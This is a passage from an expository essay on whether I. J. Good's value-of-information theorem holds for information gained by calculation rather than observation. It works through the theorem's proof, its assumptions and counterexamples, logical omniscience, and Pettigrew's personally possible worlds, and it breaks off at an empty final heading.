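# Does Good's value-of-information theorem hold for information gained by calculation?

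## Good's theorem and its proof

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose between options whose consequences are uncertain. It says that, under standard assumptions, someone who can learn something for free before making a choice never expects to do worse by learning it, and expects to do better whenever the new information might change the choice. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. Many people have since drawn from it the rule that one should never turn down free information. The philosopher Wheeler describes this rule as lore among Bayesians, who represent beliefs by probabilities, and says it is sometimes called "Good's Principle".

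### The terms, in one example

Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups. A player may lift one cup and wins a prize if the coin is under it. Let $K$ be the statement that the coin is under the left cup.

A *state* is a way the world might be that, together with an act, fixes the outcome. Here the states are $K$ and not-$K$, and the *acts* are lifting the left cup and lifting the right. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the player values an outcome. The prize has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, so lifting the left cup yields 1 if $K$ and 0 if not-$K$, while lifting the right cup yields 0 if $K$ and 1 if not-$K$.

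The player does not know where the coin is, but thinks it is more likely to be on the left. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the player's credence in $K$ is 0.6. Decision theorists usually require credences to be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability: a statement that must be true gets 1, a statement that cannot be true gets 0, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of the credences in each. The usual defence is that incoherent credences expose their owner to a sure loss. A player with credence 0.6 in both $K$ and not-$K$ would think 0.6 a fair price for each of two tickets, one paying 1 if $K$ and the other paying 1 if not-$K$, but together the tickets cost 1.2 and return exactly 1.

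The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the player's credences. Lifting the left cup has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and lifting the right cup has 0.4. A player who maximises expected utility and must choose now will lift the left cup, so choosing now is worth 0.6.

Now let the player use a metal detector first, free of charge. It points to the correct cup 80% of the time, wherever the coin is. That 80% is a *likelihood*, the probability of a given result if a given state obtains. Multiplying the credence in each state by the likelihoods gives the player's credence in every combination of coin and report:

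| | $K$ (coin on the left) | not-$K$ (coin on the right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector points left | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Detector points right | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Bayesians hold that the player should respond to the detector by *conditionalization*, which means that on learning $e$, the player replaces their old credences with those credences conditional on $e$. The old credence in $K$ conditional on $e$, written $\Pr(K \mid e)$, is the old credence in $K$ and $e$ together, divided by the old credence in $e$. If the detector points left, the credence in $K$ rises to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86, and the player lifts the left cup. If it points right, the credence in $K$ falls to 0.12/0.44, about 0.27, and the player lifts the right cup, with a credence of about 0.73 that they will win.

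Before using the detector, the player has credence 0.56 that it will point left and 0.44 that it will point right. The expected utility of testing first is therefore 0.56 × (0.48/0.56) + 0.44 × (0.32/0.44) = 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. The *value of information* is the expected utility of learning and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing now. Here it is 0.2.

Following the detector can make the player worse off. The player has credence 0.12 that the coin is on the left and the detector points to the right, in which case following it loses a prize that an uninformed choice would have won. The player has credence 0.32 that the coin is on the right and the detector points to the right, in which case following it wins a prize that an uninformed choice would have missed. The gain of 0.2 is the difference between these two credences.

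True information can also cause this kind of harm. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example. Someone divides their credence equally between sun, wind and rain. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but the day is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. Learning whether it was raining was still worthwhile in expectation. By their own credences, they had a two-thirds chance of going out, with an average of 10, and a one-third chance of staying in, with 8. That averages about 9.3, compared with 8 without learning. The theorem is about this kind of average and does not guarantee a better outcome in any single case.

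### The proof

Suppose an agent can either choose one of the acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$ now or first perform a free experiment and then choose. The states are $K_1, K_2, \dots$, and the possible results of the experiment are $e_1, e_2, \dots$, exactly one of which will occur. According to the theorem, the expected utility of experimenting and then choosing is at least as great as that of choosing now. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes the proof in a notation that makes its structure clear. $\Pr$ stands for the agent's credences before the experiment, and $U(A_j \,\&\, K_i)$ for the utility of act $A_j$ in state $K_i$.

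Choosing now is worth as much as the best act:

$$\max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\, U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

The proof uses the same $\Pr(K_i)$ for every act $j$, so it assumes *act-state independence*, meaning that neither learning nor acting changes the probabilities of the states.

The next step divides each state according to the result that would accompany it. Since exactly one result must occur, the likelihoods $\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)$ add up to 1 for each state, and multiplying by them and summing over the results changes nothing:

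$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\, U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

The proof also requires the agent to have a definite likelihood for every result in every state, and a single set of credences that covers states and results together, as the table did for the coin and the detector.

Now for the other option. Once the agent has seen the result $e_k$, the best act is worth

$$\max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i \mid e_k)\, U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

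This step uses conditionalization, because it takes the new credences to be the old conditional ones. It also assumes that the acts and states are unchanged, because $A_j$, $K_i$ and their utilities are written with the same symbols as before.

Seen from before the experiment, the informed choice is worth the average of these values, weighted by the agent's credence in each result:

$$\sum_k \Pr(e_k)\, \max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i \mid e_k)\, U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

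Taking this average assumes that the agent is certain they will update by conditionalization and then choose the best act. The formula also subtracts nothing for the experiment, because the theorem assumes that the experiment has no cost.

Bayes's theorem, a direct consequence of the definition of conditional credence, allows $\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\Pr(K_i)/\Pr(e_k)$ to replace $\Pr(K_i \mid e_k)$. The factor $\Pr(e_k)$ is the same for all acts, so it can move inside the maximum, where it cancels:

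$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\, U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

This formula and the second are identical from the sum over states onwards and differ only in the order of their first two operations. If $g(k,j)$ is the common part, the contribution of act $j$ under result $k$, then choosing now is worth $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$ and the informed choice is worth $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$.

The last step of the proof is that a sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums. Under each result, the act that is best overall contributes no more than the act that is best for that result. Its total over all the results is therefore at most the sum of the maxima.

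In the cup game, $g$ has four values:

| | Lift left | Lift right | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector points left | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Detector points right | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Someone who chooses now must stay in one column and gets at best 0.60, while someone who tests first can change columns from row to row and gets 0.80. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the uninformed agent to a government that must impose one tax regime on the whole United States, and the informed agent to one that can choose the best regime for each part of the country. The second government cannot do worse, because it could always impose the same regime everywhere.

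Pettigrew gives the exact condition for the gain to be more than zero: the agent must give some positive credence to a result after which the act they would have chosen now is no longer among the best. Otherwise that act has the largest entry in every row, so its column total equals the sum of the maxima and the gain is zero. Skyrms's wording, that the gain is strictly positive if the maximum is not the same for every result, is too loose. If the second act paid nothing in either state, the two row maxima would be 0.48 and 0.12, but the detector would still be useless. A detector that is correct only 55% of the time is also useless for this decision. If it points to the right-hand cup, the player's credence in $K$ drops from 0.6 to about 0.55, and they still lift the left cup. The detector becomes valuable only when its reliability passes 60%, because the player would then follow it against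 their first inclination.

The theorem also follows, with almost no algebra, from what the statistician Leonard Savage called the Sure Thing Principle. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans would. He should then buy it without waiting to find out. Pettigrew applies the principle to learning itself. Whatever the agent learns, the act they then choose will have at least as high an expected utility, by their new credences, as the act they would have chosen in ignorance. They will be content to have learned, whichever result comes up, so they should want to learn before they know the result.

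### When an assumption fails

Each assumption rules out something that could happen, and in most cases it is easy to construct an example where the theorem fails without it.

Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" information must take no time and forgo no opportunities, as well as cost no money. The player in the cup game should pay at most 0.2 for the detector. Even free information can be ruinous if an agent never stops gathering it. Skyrms imagines an agent who always has another free experiment available and can always postpone the decision. An agent who followed the theorem at every step would never act. The theorem compares choosing now with learning and then choosing, so it doesn't cover a policy of learning forever without choosing.

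The experiment must also leave the acts and their consequences unchanged. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, and Costello answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader could first look up who the villain is, but then the novel would lose its suspense and the biography would be the better choice. One could count the lost suspense as a hidden cost of the information, and according to Wheeler the lore explains all supposed exceptions this way.

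That reply does not work for a case which Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial, and the agent thinks them equally likely. A glance rules out only the position directly opposite the hand, so if the hand is at 2, the agent learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3. The agent is offered two bets, one on an odd number and one on an even number, each of which costs 6 and pays 10 if it wins. Before looking, the agent thinks odd and even equally likely, so neither bet is worth taking. But a glance at a hand that points to 2 leaves two odd positions and one even, so the agent bets on odd and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the agent can predict that looking will lead to a loss of 6, even though the glance costs nothing and everything learned from it is true. The case violates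 the requirement that exactly one of the possible results be true, since "1, 2 or 3" and "2, 3 or 4" are both true when the hand is at 2. Anyone who knew exactly which of the four results they had received could work out where the hand was, so the example depends on the agent being unable to tell exactly what their evidence is. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. Ahmed and Salow reply that the matter is at least not obvious, and that a theorem which depends on it is not a platitude.

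The proof also makes assumptions about the agent's own future conduct. Skyrms describes a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain, which will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Skyrms also describes a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither should want the information. An agent who will in fact update perfectly but doubts it may also have reason to refuse the information, because the average in the proof is the agent's own forecast.

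The likelihoods are also the agent's own. Ahmed and Salow stress this with the example of a racing tip: the bettor need not think the tipster is reliable, and only needs some opinion about how reliable the tipster is. The theorem then holds relative to the bettor's own probabilities, but a bettor whose opinion is wrong can do worse by using the tip. Suppose the detector in the cup game actually points at random, and the coin is on the left 60% of the time. A player who thinks the detector is 80% reliable will follow it and win half the time, but would have won 60% of the time by ignoring it and choosing left.

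Schwarz's objection to the single set of credences is harder to dismiss than the stories about worms and matches. The proof weights each result by the agent's present credence that it will occur. But the agent has not yet decided whether to look, and the value of looking depends on their credence in each result on the supposition that they do look. The two credences can differ if the decision to look bears on what there is to see. Schwarz calls the averaging formula a "hand-wavy shortcut" for this reason. The shortcut is harmless in the example of the cups and the detector, because the coin stays where it is whether or not the player tests.

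### Ramsey, Hosiasson, Savage and Good

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence, and said he found the question perplexing. He took probability to be a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, the probability of rain given a glance at the sky is just as correct as its probability given the full forecast, since each is correct relative to its own evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the same objection in 1957, using the example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse, and Good set out to answer Ayer.

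By then the answer had been found several times. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930, had left a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages, which Skyrms found in the Ramsey archive in 1986. Ramsey's argument uses a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the agent's credence in some statement. The curve is highest towards the ends, where the agent is nearly certain, and sags in between. An experiment moves the credence to one of two values, one higher and one lower than the starting credence, and the straight line joining those two points on the curve lies above the curve between them. The height of the line at the starting credence is the value of choosing after the experiment, and its distance above the curve is the gain. In the cup game, the starting credence is 0.6, where the curve is at 0.6 and the line is at 0.8.

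Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, published a similar argument in 1931. She compared two people who make the same long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each event. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, illustrates the argument with coins drawn from a bag. The coins are fair on average, but red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour before betting can expect to win at least as much as one who does not. Torsell considers Good's result the more general of the two. But Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with the broader result that a more informative experiment is always worth at least as much as a less informative one. Good's theorem is then the special case in which the less informative experiment is no experiment at all.

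Savage proved the theorem in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which set up the framework of states, acts and consequences still used to state it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sample information in a 1961 textbook. In a new preface to his own book, Savage (1972) acknowledged that Schlaifer had developed his ideas independently. Good cited Raiffa and Schlaifer, along with a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley that contains part of the proof, and claimed little originality for the mathematics. According to Torsell, Good thought the main value of his note was that it connected Ayer's puzzle with the principle of maximising expected utility, which Ayer and the other philosophers who discussed the puzzle had failed to do.

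Good also saw that his theorem did not directly answer Ayer's puzzle. The theorem is about whether to gather new evidence, while Ayer had asked why one should use all the evidence one already has. Good therefore treated the evidence in hand as a written record. Consulting the record is then an observation like any other, so the theorem implies that one should consult it if doing so uses no resources.

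The proof of Good's theorem needs an agent who is uncertain of the result, has a likelihood for it in every state, and has credences that stay coherent when the agent finds it out. Calculation may not meet these conditions, although it seems close to looking up a record, because the answer already follows from what the agent knows. Savage's example was a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Does Good's theorem still hold when the free information comes from calculation, and if some of its assumptions fail there, can a weaker set replace them?

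## Why a perfect reasoner learns nothing by calculating

Savage described the bet on a remote digit of pi in 1967, the year of Good's note, in a paper on difficulties in the theory of personal probability. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the bettor can find it by arithmetic alone. Savage pointed out that the bettor would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

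The cost of calculating is the less serious problem, since Good's theorem sets costs aside and one can always subtract the cost of a calculation from its value. The more serious problem is that the bettor needs credences between 0 and 1 about the digit to work out that value in Good's way, and the theory does not allow them.

### Why the digits of pi have probability 0 or 1

In the standard mathematics of probability, a statement corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and an agent's credence in the statement is the probability of that set. The set of all states has probability 1. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, apply this to the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. Unlike the weather, pi is the same in every state, so "the sixth digit is 2" is true in every state and has probability 1, while "the sixth digit is 7"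 is true in no state and has probability 0. Statements about digits that nobody has computed also have probability 1 or 0.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also make the point with a betting game devised by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. A bookmaker names a fair price for some quantity, and a gambler then decides whether to buy or sell at that price. A bookmaker who thinks all ten digits equally likely will price the sixth digit at their average, 4.5. The digit is 2, so if the gambler sells at 4.5, the bookmaker loses 2.5 in every state. By de Finetti's standard, every price except 2 is incoherent. But this loss differs from the one in the previous section because the gambler has to know the digit to exploit the bookmaker. The player in that section had credence 0.6 both that the coin was on the left and that it was not, so anyone who knew those two credences could exploit the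 player.

Philosophers call certainty of every logical and mathematical truth *logical omniscience*. An agent without it has *logical uncertainty*, an intermediate credence in a statement that is provable or refutable. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) traces the requirement of omniscience to the usual definition of a state as a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. Lipman gives the example of a choice between $100 and a closed box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has a particular value, and otherwise it holds $200. Suppose it does hold $200. Anyone who has not computed the digit is unsure what is in the box, but there is no consistent state in which the box is empty. Decision theorists treat an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, so choosing the box is the same act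 as accepting a guaranteed $200. The model therefore cannot represent the uncertainty that makes the choice difficult.

Good's theorem assumes logical omniscience, though this is easy to overlook. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions as act-state independence, dynamic consistency (roughly, that the agent will later choose as they now plan to), and initial credences that are "proper" and "countably additive", meaning that they add up to 1 even over infinitely many possibilities. It doesn't list logical omniscience separately, but the condition on initial credences includes it, because those credences must be probabilities over consistent states.

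Computer scientists have a version of the same puzzle. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) asks why anyone computes anything, if the program and its input already imply the output. A physicist once objected to him that computation cannot increase information, according to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information. Abramsky replies by distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge. Someone who has a program for the digits of pi knows the billionth digit implicitly, as whatever the program would print. Running the program turns this description into a numeral. That seems a fair account of what the bettor gains, but Good's proof cannot represent this gain, because it attaches credences and utilities to states, and the description and the numeral are true of exactly the same states.

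### A dilemma for the theorem

Suppose a player names a digit from 0 to 9 and wins 1 if it is the digit at some remote decimal place of pi. An ordinary player, who thinks all ten digits equally likely, has credence 0.1 that they will win. If they can first compute the digit for free, they are sure to win. A logically omniscient player already knows the digit, so they are sure to win with or without the calculation.

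| | Guess now | Compute, then guess | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Logically omniscient player | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Good's theorem holds for the omniscient player, but only trivially. Of the ten digits the computation could produce, this player gives credence 1 to the correct one and 0 to the other nine. Only one row in the proof's table of contributions $g(k,j)$ therefore has any entries above zero. The sum of the row maxima is then the maximum of that row, which is also what the player gets by choosing now. The gain is zero for any calculation and any bet, because an omniscient player already knows the result and has chosen accordingly.

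A logically omniscient agent may be impossible in some settings. The usual complaint is that logical omniscience is unrealistic. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) adds that it leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent.

Good's theorem does not imply the ordinary player's gain of 0.9, although the gain looks like an instance of it. The proof starts from a sum over states, each weighted by its probability. Nine of the ten answers are true in no consistent state, so the player's ten credences of 0.1 are not the probabilities of sets of consistent states, and the proof does not apply to them.

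If we put the ordinary player's credences into the formulas anyway, the inequality can fail when those credences are incoherent. Suppose a player has credence 0.05 in each of the ten digits, so that the credences add up to only 0.5, and may decline to guess and take a certain 0.6 instead. Choosing now is worth 0.6. Computing first would bring 1 whatever the digit turned out to be, but weighting the ten results by the player's credences gives only 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5. By this reckoning the player should refuse a free computation that is certain to leave them better off. The proof avoids this by dividing each state among the possible results, which changes nothing only if the probabilities of the results add up to 1.

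A player who knows that there are exactly ten digits can easily correct this mistake. Other mistakes are harder to correct, because finding them requires reasoning that the agent has not yet done. If a conjecture $A$ implies another conjecture $B$, then coherent credence in $B$ cannot be lower than in $A$. But a mathematician who has not noticed the implication may well have credence 0.3 in $A$ and 0.2 in $B$. The problem also affects bets that are not about mathematics. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that a random point in a circle falls inside an inscribed square with probability 2/π, so someone who knows only a few digits of pi cannot always tell whether a bet on the point is favourable.

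### Good's dynamic probability

Good did not think that real reasoners should be certain of every mathematical truth. Under the usual axioms, if a hypothesis $H$ implies a statement $E$, then $P(E \mid H) = 1$. Good required this only once we have seen that $H$ implies $E$. A probability can then change through thought or calculation alone, and Good called such a probability *dynamic*.

In the digit game, let $H$ be the definition of pi and $E$ the statement that the remote digit is 7, and suppose that the digit is 7. Before the computation, the player may have $P(E \mid H) = 0.1$. Afterwards the player has seen that $H$ implies $E$, so $P(E \mid H)$ must be 1. The weakened axiom allows both values, so the computation can change the player's probability.

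But the weakened axiom is not enough to prove the theorem. In the cup game, the player's old credences determined the new one, whichever way the detector pointed. The weakened axiom determines the new credence only when the calculation settles the question. Suppose the player is betting on whether a large number is prime, and an hour's search for factors has found none. The player has not seen a proof either way, so the axiom permits any credence that the number is prime. Good's proof requires more, because it evaluates the later choice using the conditional credences the agent held before looking.

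The credences in the possible answers must also add up to 1. An agent can arrange this if they have seen that the answers exclude one another and cover every possibility. But if the agent is allowed to overlook an implication, they could also be allowed to overlook that two answers are incompatible. Good therefore drops the requirement of omniscience without specifying how much coherence is still required, and whether the theorem holds depends on how much is.

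### A safe and a pair of primes

The standard theory can assign the wrong value to information about the world for the same reason. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine an agent who would gain $1,000,000 by learning a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The number is in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits. How much should the agent pay for the first 20 digits?

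In a standard calculation, learning half the combination seems to be worth nothing. The agent thinks each of the thousand numbers equally likely, and will still think so after learning those 20 digits. Including the possible combinations among the states does not help. Yet the digits cut the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. If the agent has time for only $2^{20}$ attempts, then without the digits the chance of opening the safe is one in $2^{20}$, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. With the digits, the agent is sure to open the safe, and the attempt is worth $1,000,000. The standard calculation leaves out this gain because it places no limit on the search, and an agent with no such limit would open the safe with or without the digits.

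The combination is an ordinary fact that no one could work out by thought alone. But suppose the owner had derived it from a published formula that takes years to evaluate. Learning half of the formula's output would be worth just as much to an ordinary agent, but nothing to a logically omniscient one, who would already know the combination.

Halpern and Pass also give an example in which the standard theory overstates the value of information. An agent wins 100 for guessing a number chosen at random from 1 to 100, so an uninformed guess is worth 1. An informant multiplies two large primes, sends the agent the product, and will reveal the chosen number if the agent can recover the primes. The conversation is worth 99 to an agent who factors without effort, but close to nothing to one who finds factoring as hard as most cryptographers believe it to be.

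### Charging for computation

Good had already argued in 1952 that a rational agent should take the effort of thinking into account, and that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in Halpern and Pass, 2014). *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates this with a game in which the player is given a random odd number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1, so answering is worthwhile only for a player who is more than 99.9% sure. If computing took no effort, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. But computing can never bring more than $1 above declining, so most people would decline once the number was long enough.

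In the framework that Halpern and Pass propose, the agent chooses a program, which then selects the act, and the agent's utility depends on both the act and the computing resources the program uses. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain why a penalty for computing is not enough to account for Savage's bettor. Once the player has seen the number, two of the available programs need very little computation. One prints "prime" and stops, and the other prints "not prime" and stops. A logically omniscient player would choose the correct one without having to compute the answer, so the penalty would make no difference.

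Halpern and Pass therefore add states that are mathematically impossible. If the number is in fact prime, the agent can still give some probability to states in which it is composite. The agent can also be unsure how long a program will run, although that too is a mathematical fact. With these states in place, Halpern and Pass define the *value of computational information*. Let $u_M$ be the utility of running program $M$, with the cost of running it taken into account, and let $q$ range over the possible pieces of information, exactly one of which is true. When the agent has no other private information, the value is

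$$\sum_q \Pr(q)\, \sup_M E[u_M \mid q] \;-\; \sup_M E[u_M].$$

Here $E$ is an expected value. The supremum, $\sup$, replaces the maximum because there may be infinitely many programs and no best one.

In one of their examples, the agent has to judge whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and declining is worth 1. Suppose a wrong answer is worth −10. The agent knows that some fast program always answers correctly, but does not know which. If the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or composite and has no useful test, a guess is worth 0 on average, so the agent declines. Learning which program is correct raises the expected utility from 1 to 10, so the information is worth 9. Only about one in 27 numbers below $2^{40}$ is prime, so if the number is instead drawn at random from that range, always answering "not prime" is worth about 9.25 and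 the same information adds only about 0.75. A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing in either case.

This value is never negative, provided that receiving the information uses no resources and does not change what the programs do or what resources they use. Halpern and Pass do not state or prove this, but the formula has the same form as the comparison in Good's proof, with programs in place of acts. The last step of that proof applies directly, because an informed agent can still run the program they would have run without the information.

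This version of Good's theorem covers an agent who is uncertain about mathematics, but it assumes much of what was in doubt. The agent must have coherent probabilities over the enlarged set of states, update them by conditionalization, and find the best program without effort. Halpern and Pass acknowledge in their 2014 paper that they do not count the computation players need to work out which program is best, and they defend this for players with enough experience of the programs. Someone meeting a problem for the first time has no such experience, and choosing a good method may be harder than the original calculation.

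Halpern and Pass consider a stricter definition, in which the agent chooses the program before the information arrives and the program must use whatever comes. Using information can itself lower the agent's payoff. In another of their examples, an agent can read a series of independent signals before guessing whether a bit is 0 or 1. If each signal is right 80% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1 and reading a signal reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent should read one signal and ignore the rest. The signals it ignores do it no harm, but a program that had to read every signal could leave the agent worse off than having none.

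The use of impossible states also needs a defence. Lipman calculates that an agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2 may need at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible, and must then compare all the acts that can be defined on them. Lipman's more serious worry concerns conditional preferences. Suppose an agent must choose between three envelopes and learns that $a$ holds $10 more than $b$, $b$ holds $10 more than $c$, and $c$ holds $10 more than $a$. It is unclear which envelope the agent should prefer. Good's proof needs a credence conditional on every result the agent gives positive probability, and if the agent is logically uncertain, some of those results may be contradictions it has not yet noticed.

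## Probabilities for answers a reasoner has not yet ruled out

An agent who gives credence to mathematically impossible states needs a rule for which ones to include. Without any of them, the agent is logically omniscient and gains nothing by calculating. If the agent includes all of them, even those they can see are contradictory, their credences may be as useless for planning as those of the player who gave each of the ten digits a credence of 0.05. Good's proof requires a set of possibilities that includes the wrong answers the agent has not yet ruled out, and the agent's credences over that set must add up to 1.

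*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) takes up Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi and proposes a small change to the standard theory, which treats a state as possible if it is logically consistent. Hacking instead treats a state as possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) explains how this changes the axioms. People must be certain of a logical truth only if they know that it is one. They must add their credences in two statements to get their credence in "one or the other" only if they know that the two cannot both be true.

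Savage's bettor may then have credence 0.1 in each digit. The bettor knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so the ten credences must add up to 1, but the bettor has not yet ruled out any digit.

The change also treats mathematical learning like empirical learning. Computing the digit rules out nine possibilities, as would reading it in a printed table. Daniel Garber, who worked on the same problem in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thought it absurd to treat the two kinds of learning differently. On this view, not knowing the least prime number above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

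### Personally possible worlds

Hacking's change needs a defence because there are arguments for the standard theory. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, finds a defence by examining those arguments. The first is the argument about sure losses. The second is that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every possible world. In both arguments, the objection to incoherent credences is that they are worse than some alternative in every possible world, so both depend on which worlds count as possible.

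To assess whether a choice is rational, Pettigrew considers the *personally possible* worlds, which are those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. Some of them may be logically impossible. Considering only the actual world would make every unlucky choice irrational, and considering only worlds that could really have existed would still be too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so one of them could not have been a protégé of the activist Ella Baker without the other being one too. But someone who has never learned that they were the same man could reasonably think this possible. Pettigrew thinks that ignorance of logic should be treated the same way, because being rational means doing one's best from a limited perspective. Unlike Hacking's definition of personal possibility, which relied on what a person knows, Pettigrew's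 works even if people have only credences and no all-or-nothing attitudes such as knowledge.

A student who has just learned to draw truth tables may not see at a glance that Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true in every case. The student draws the table and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Under the standard theory, the student was irrational not to be certain before drawing the table, whereas under Pettigrew's, the student had simply not yet ruled out the worlds in which the formula is false.

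The resulting requirement is called *Personal Probabilism*. A statement has the value 1 in worlds where it is true and 0 in worlds where it is false. The agent's credence in each statement must be a weighted average of that statement's values across the personally possible worlds, with the same non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for every statement. By a theorem of de Finetti's, credences meet this condition exactly when no set of bets at the corresponding prices loses money in every personally possible world.

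Pettigrew illustrates the requirement with an agent who has credences in three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is in fact the sentence "$A$ or $B$". Suppose the agent has credence 0.3 in $A$ and 0.4 in $B$. The permitted credences in $C$ narrow as the agent reasons:

| What the agent has noticed | Worlds left | Permitted credence in $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
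| $C$ is the sentence "$A$ or $B$" | 4 | From 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Also, $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true | 3 | Exactly 0.7 |

The mathematician who gave probability 0.3 to one conjecture and 0.2 to a second, which the first implies, therefore satisfies Personal Probabilism until they notice the implication. The player with credence 0.05 in each digit violates Personal Probabilism from the start, because they have already ruled out every world in which none of the ten digits is correct.

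### Good's theorem over these worlds

Pettigrew restates Good's theorem with personally possible worlds in place of consistent states. Let $c(w)$ be the agent's credence in world $w$, and $u(a,w)$ the utility of act $a$ in that world. The calculation will show which of the sets $E_1, \dots, E_k$ contains the actual world, and each personally possible world belongs to exactly one of these sets. Let $a$ be the best act by the agent's present credences, and $a_i$ the best act after learning $E_i$. According to the theorem,

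$$\sum_w c(w)\,u(a,w) \;\le\; \sum_i \sum_{w \in E_i} c(w)\,u(a_i,w).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now and the right side is the value of calculating first. To see why the inequality holds, take a single result $E_i$. An agent who conditionalizes on it sets the credence of every world outside $E_i$ to 0 and multiplies the credences of the worlds inside $E_i$ by the same factor. By these new credences $a_i$ is at least as good as $a$. Dividing by the common factor gives

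$$\sum_{w \in E_i} c(w)\,u(a_i,w) \;\ge\; \sum_{w \in E_i} c(w)\,u(a,w),$$

and adding up these inequalities over all the results gives the theorem. No step depends on whether the worlds are logically possible. The proof needs only that the credences in the worlds add up to 1, that every act has a utility in every world, that exactly one result is true in each world, and that the agent conditionalizes.

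The digit game has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit, and the player has credence 0.1 in each. Guessing now has an expected value of 0.1, and computing the digit first has an expected value of 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1. The gain of 0.9, which the original proof could not establish, is now an ordinary instance of the theorem.

This version of the proof also assumes that the agent has a separate credence in each world. Pettigrew gives another version for agents with less detailed credences. It replaces conditionalization with *superconditioning*, which means updating as if by conditionalization in a larger space that contains the evidence.

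The theorem requires every act to have a utility in every world. The digit game meets this requirement, because the rules fix what each guess wins if the digit is 7. The requirement is harder to meet with Lipman's three envelopes. No three amounts fit the circle of comparisons, so the description leaves open what someone would get by choosing any of the envelopes. Each world could specify the amounts as well, but they would contradict at least one of the comparisons. An agent who is uncertain about mathematics can therefore use the theorem only if they can attach definite outcomes to their acts, even in worlds that turn out to be inconsistent.

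### How much calculation is worth paying for

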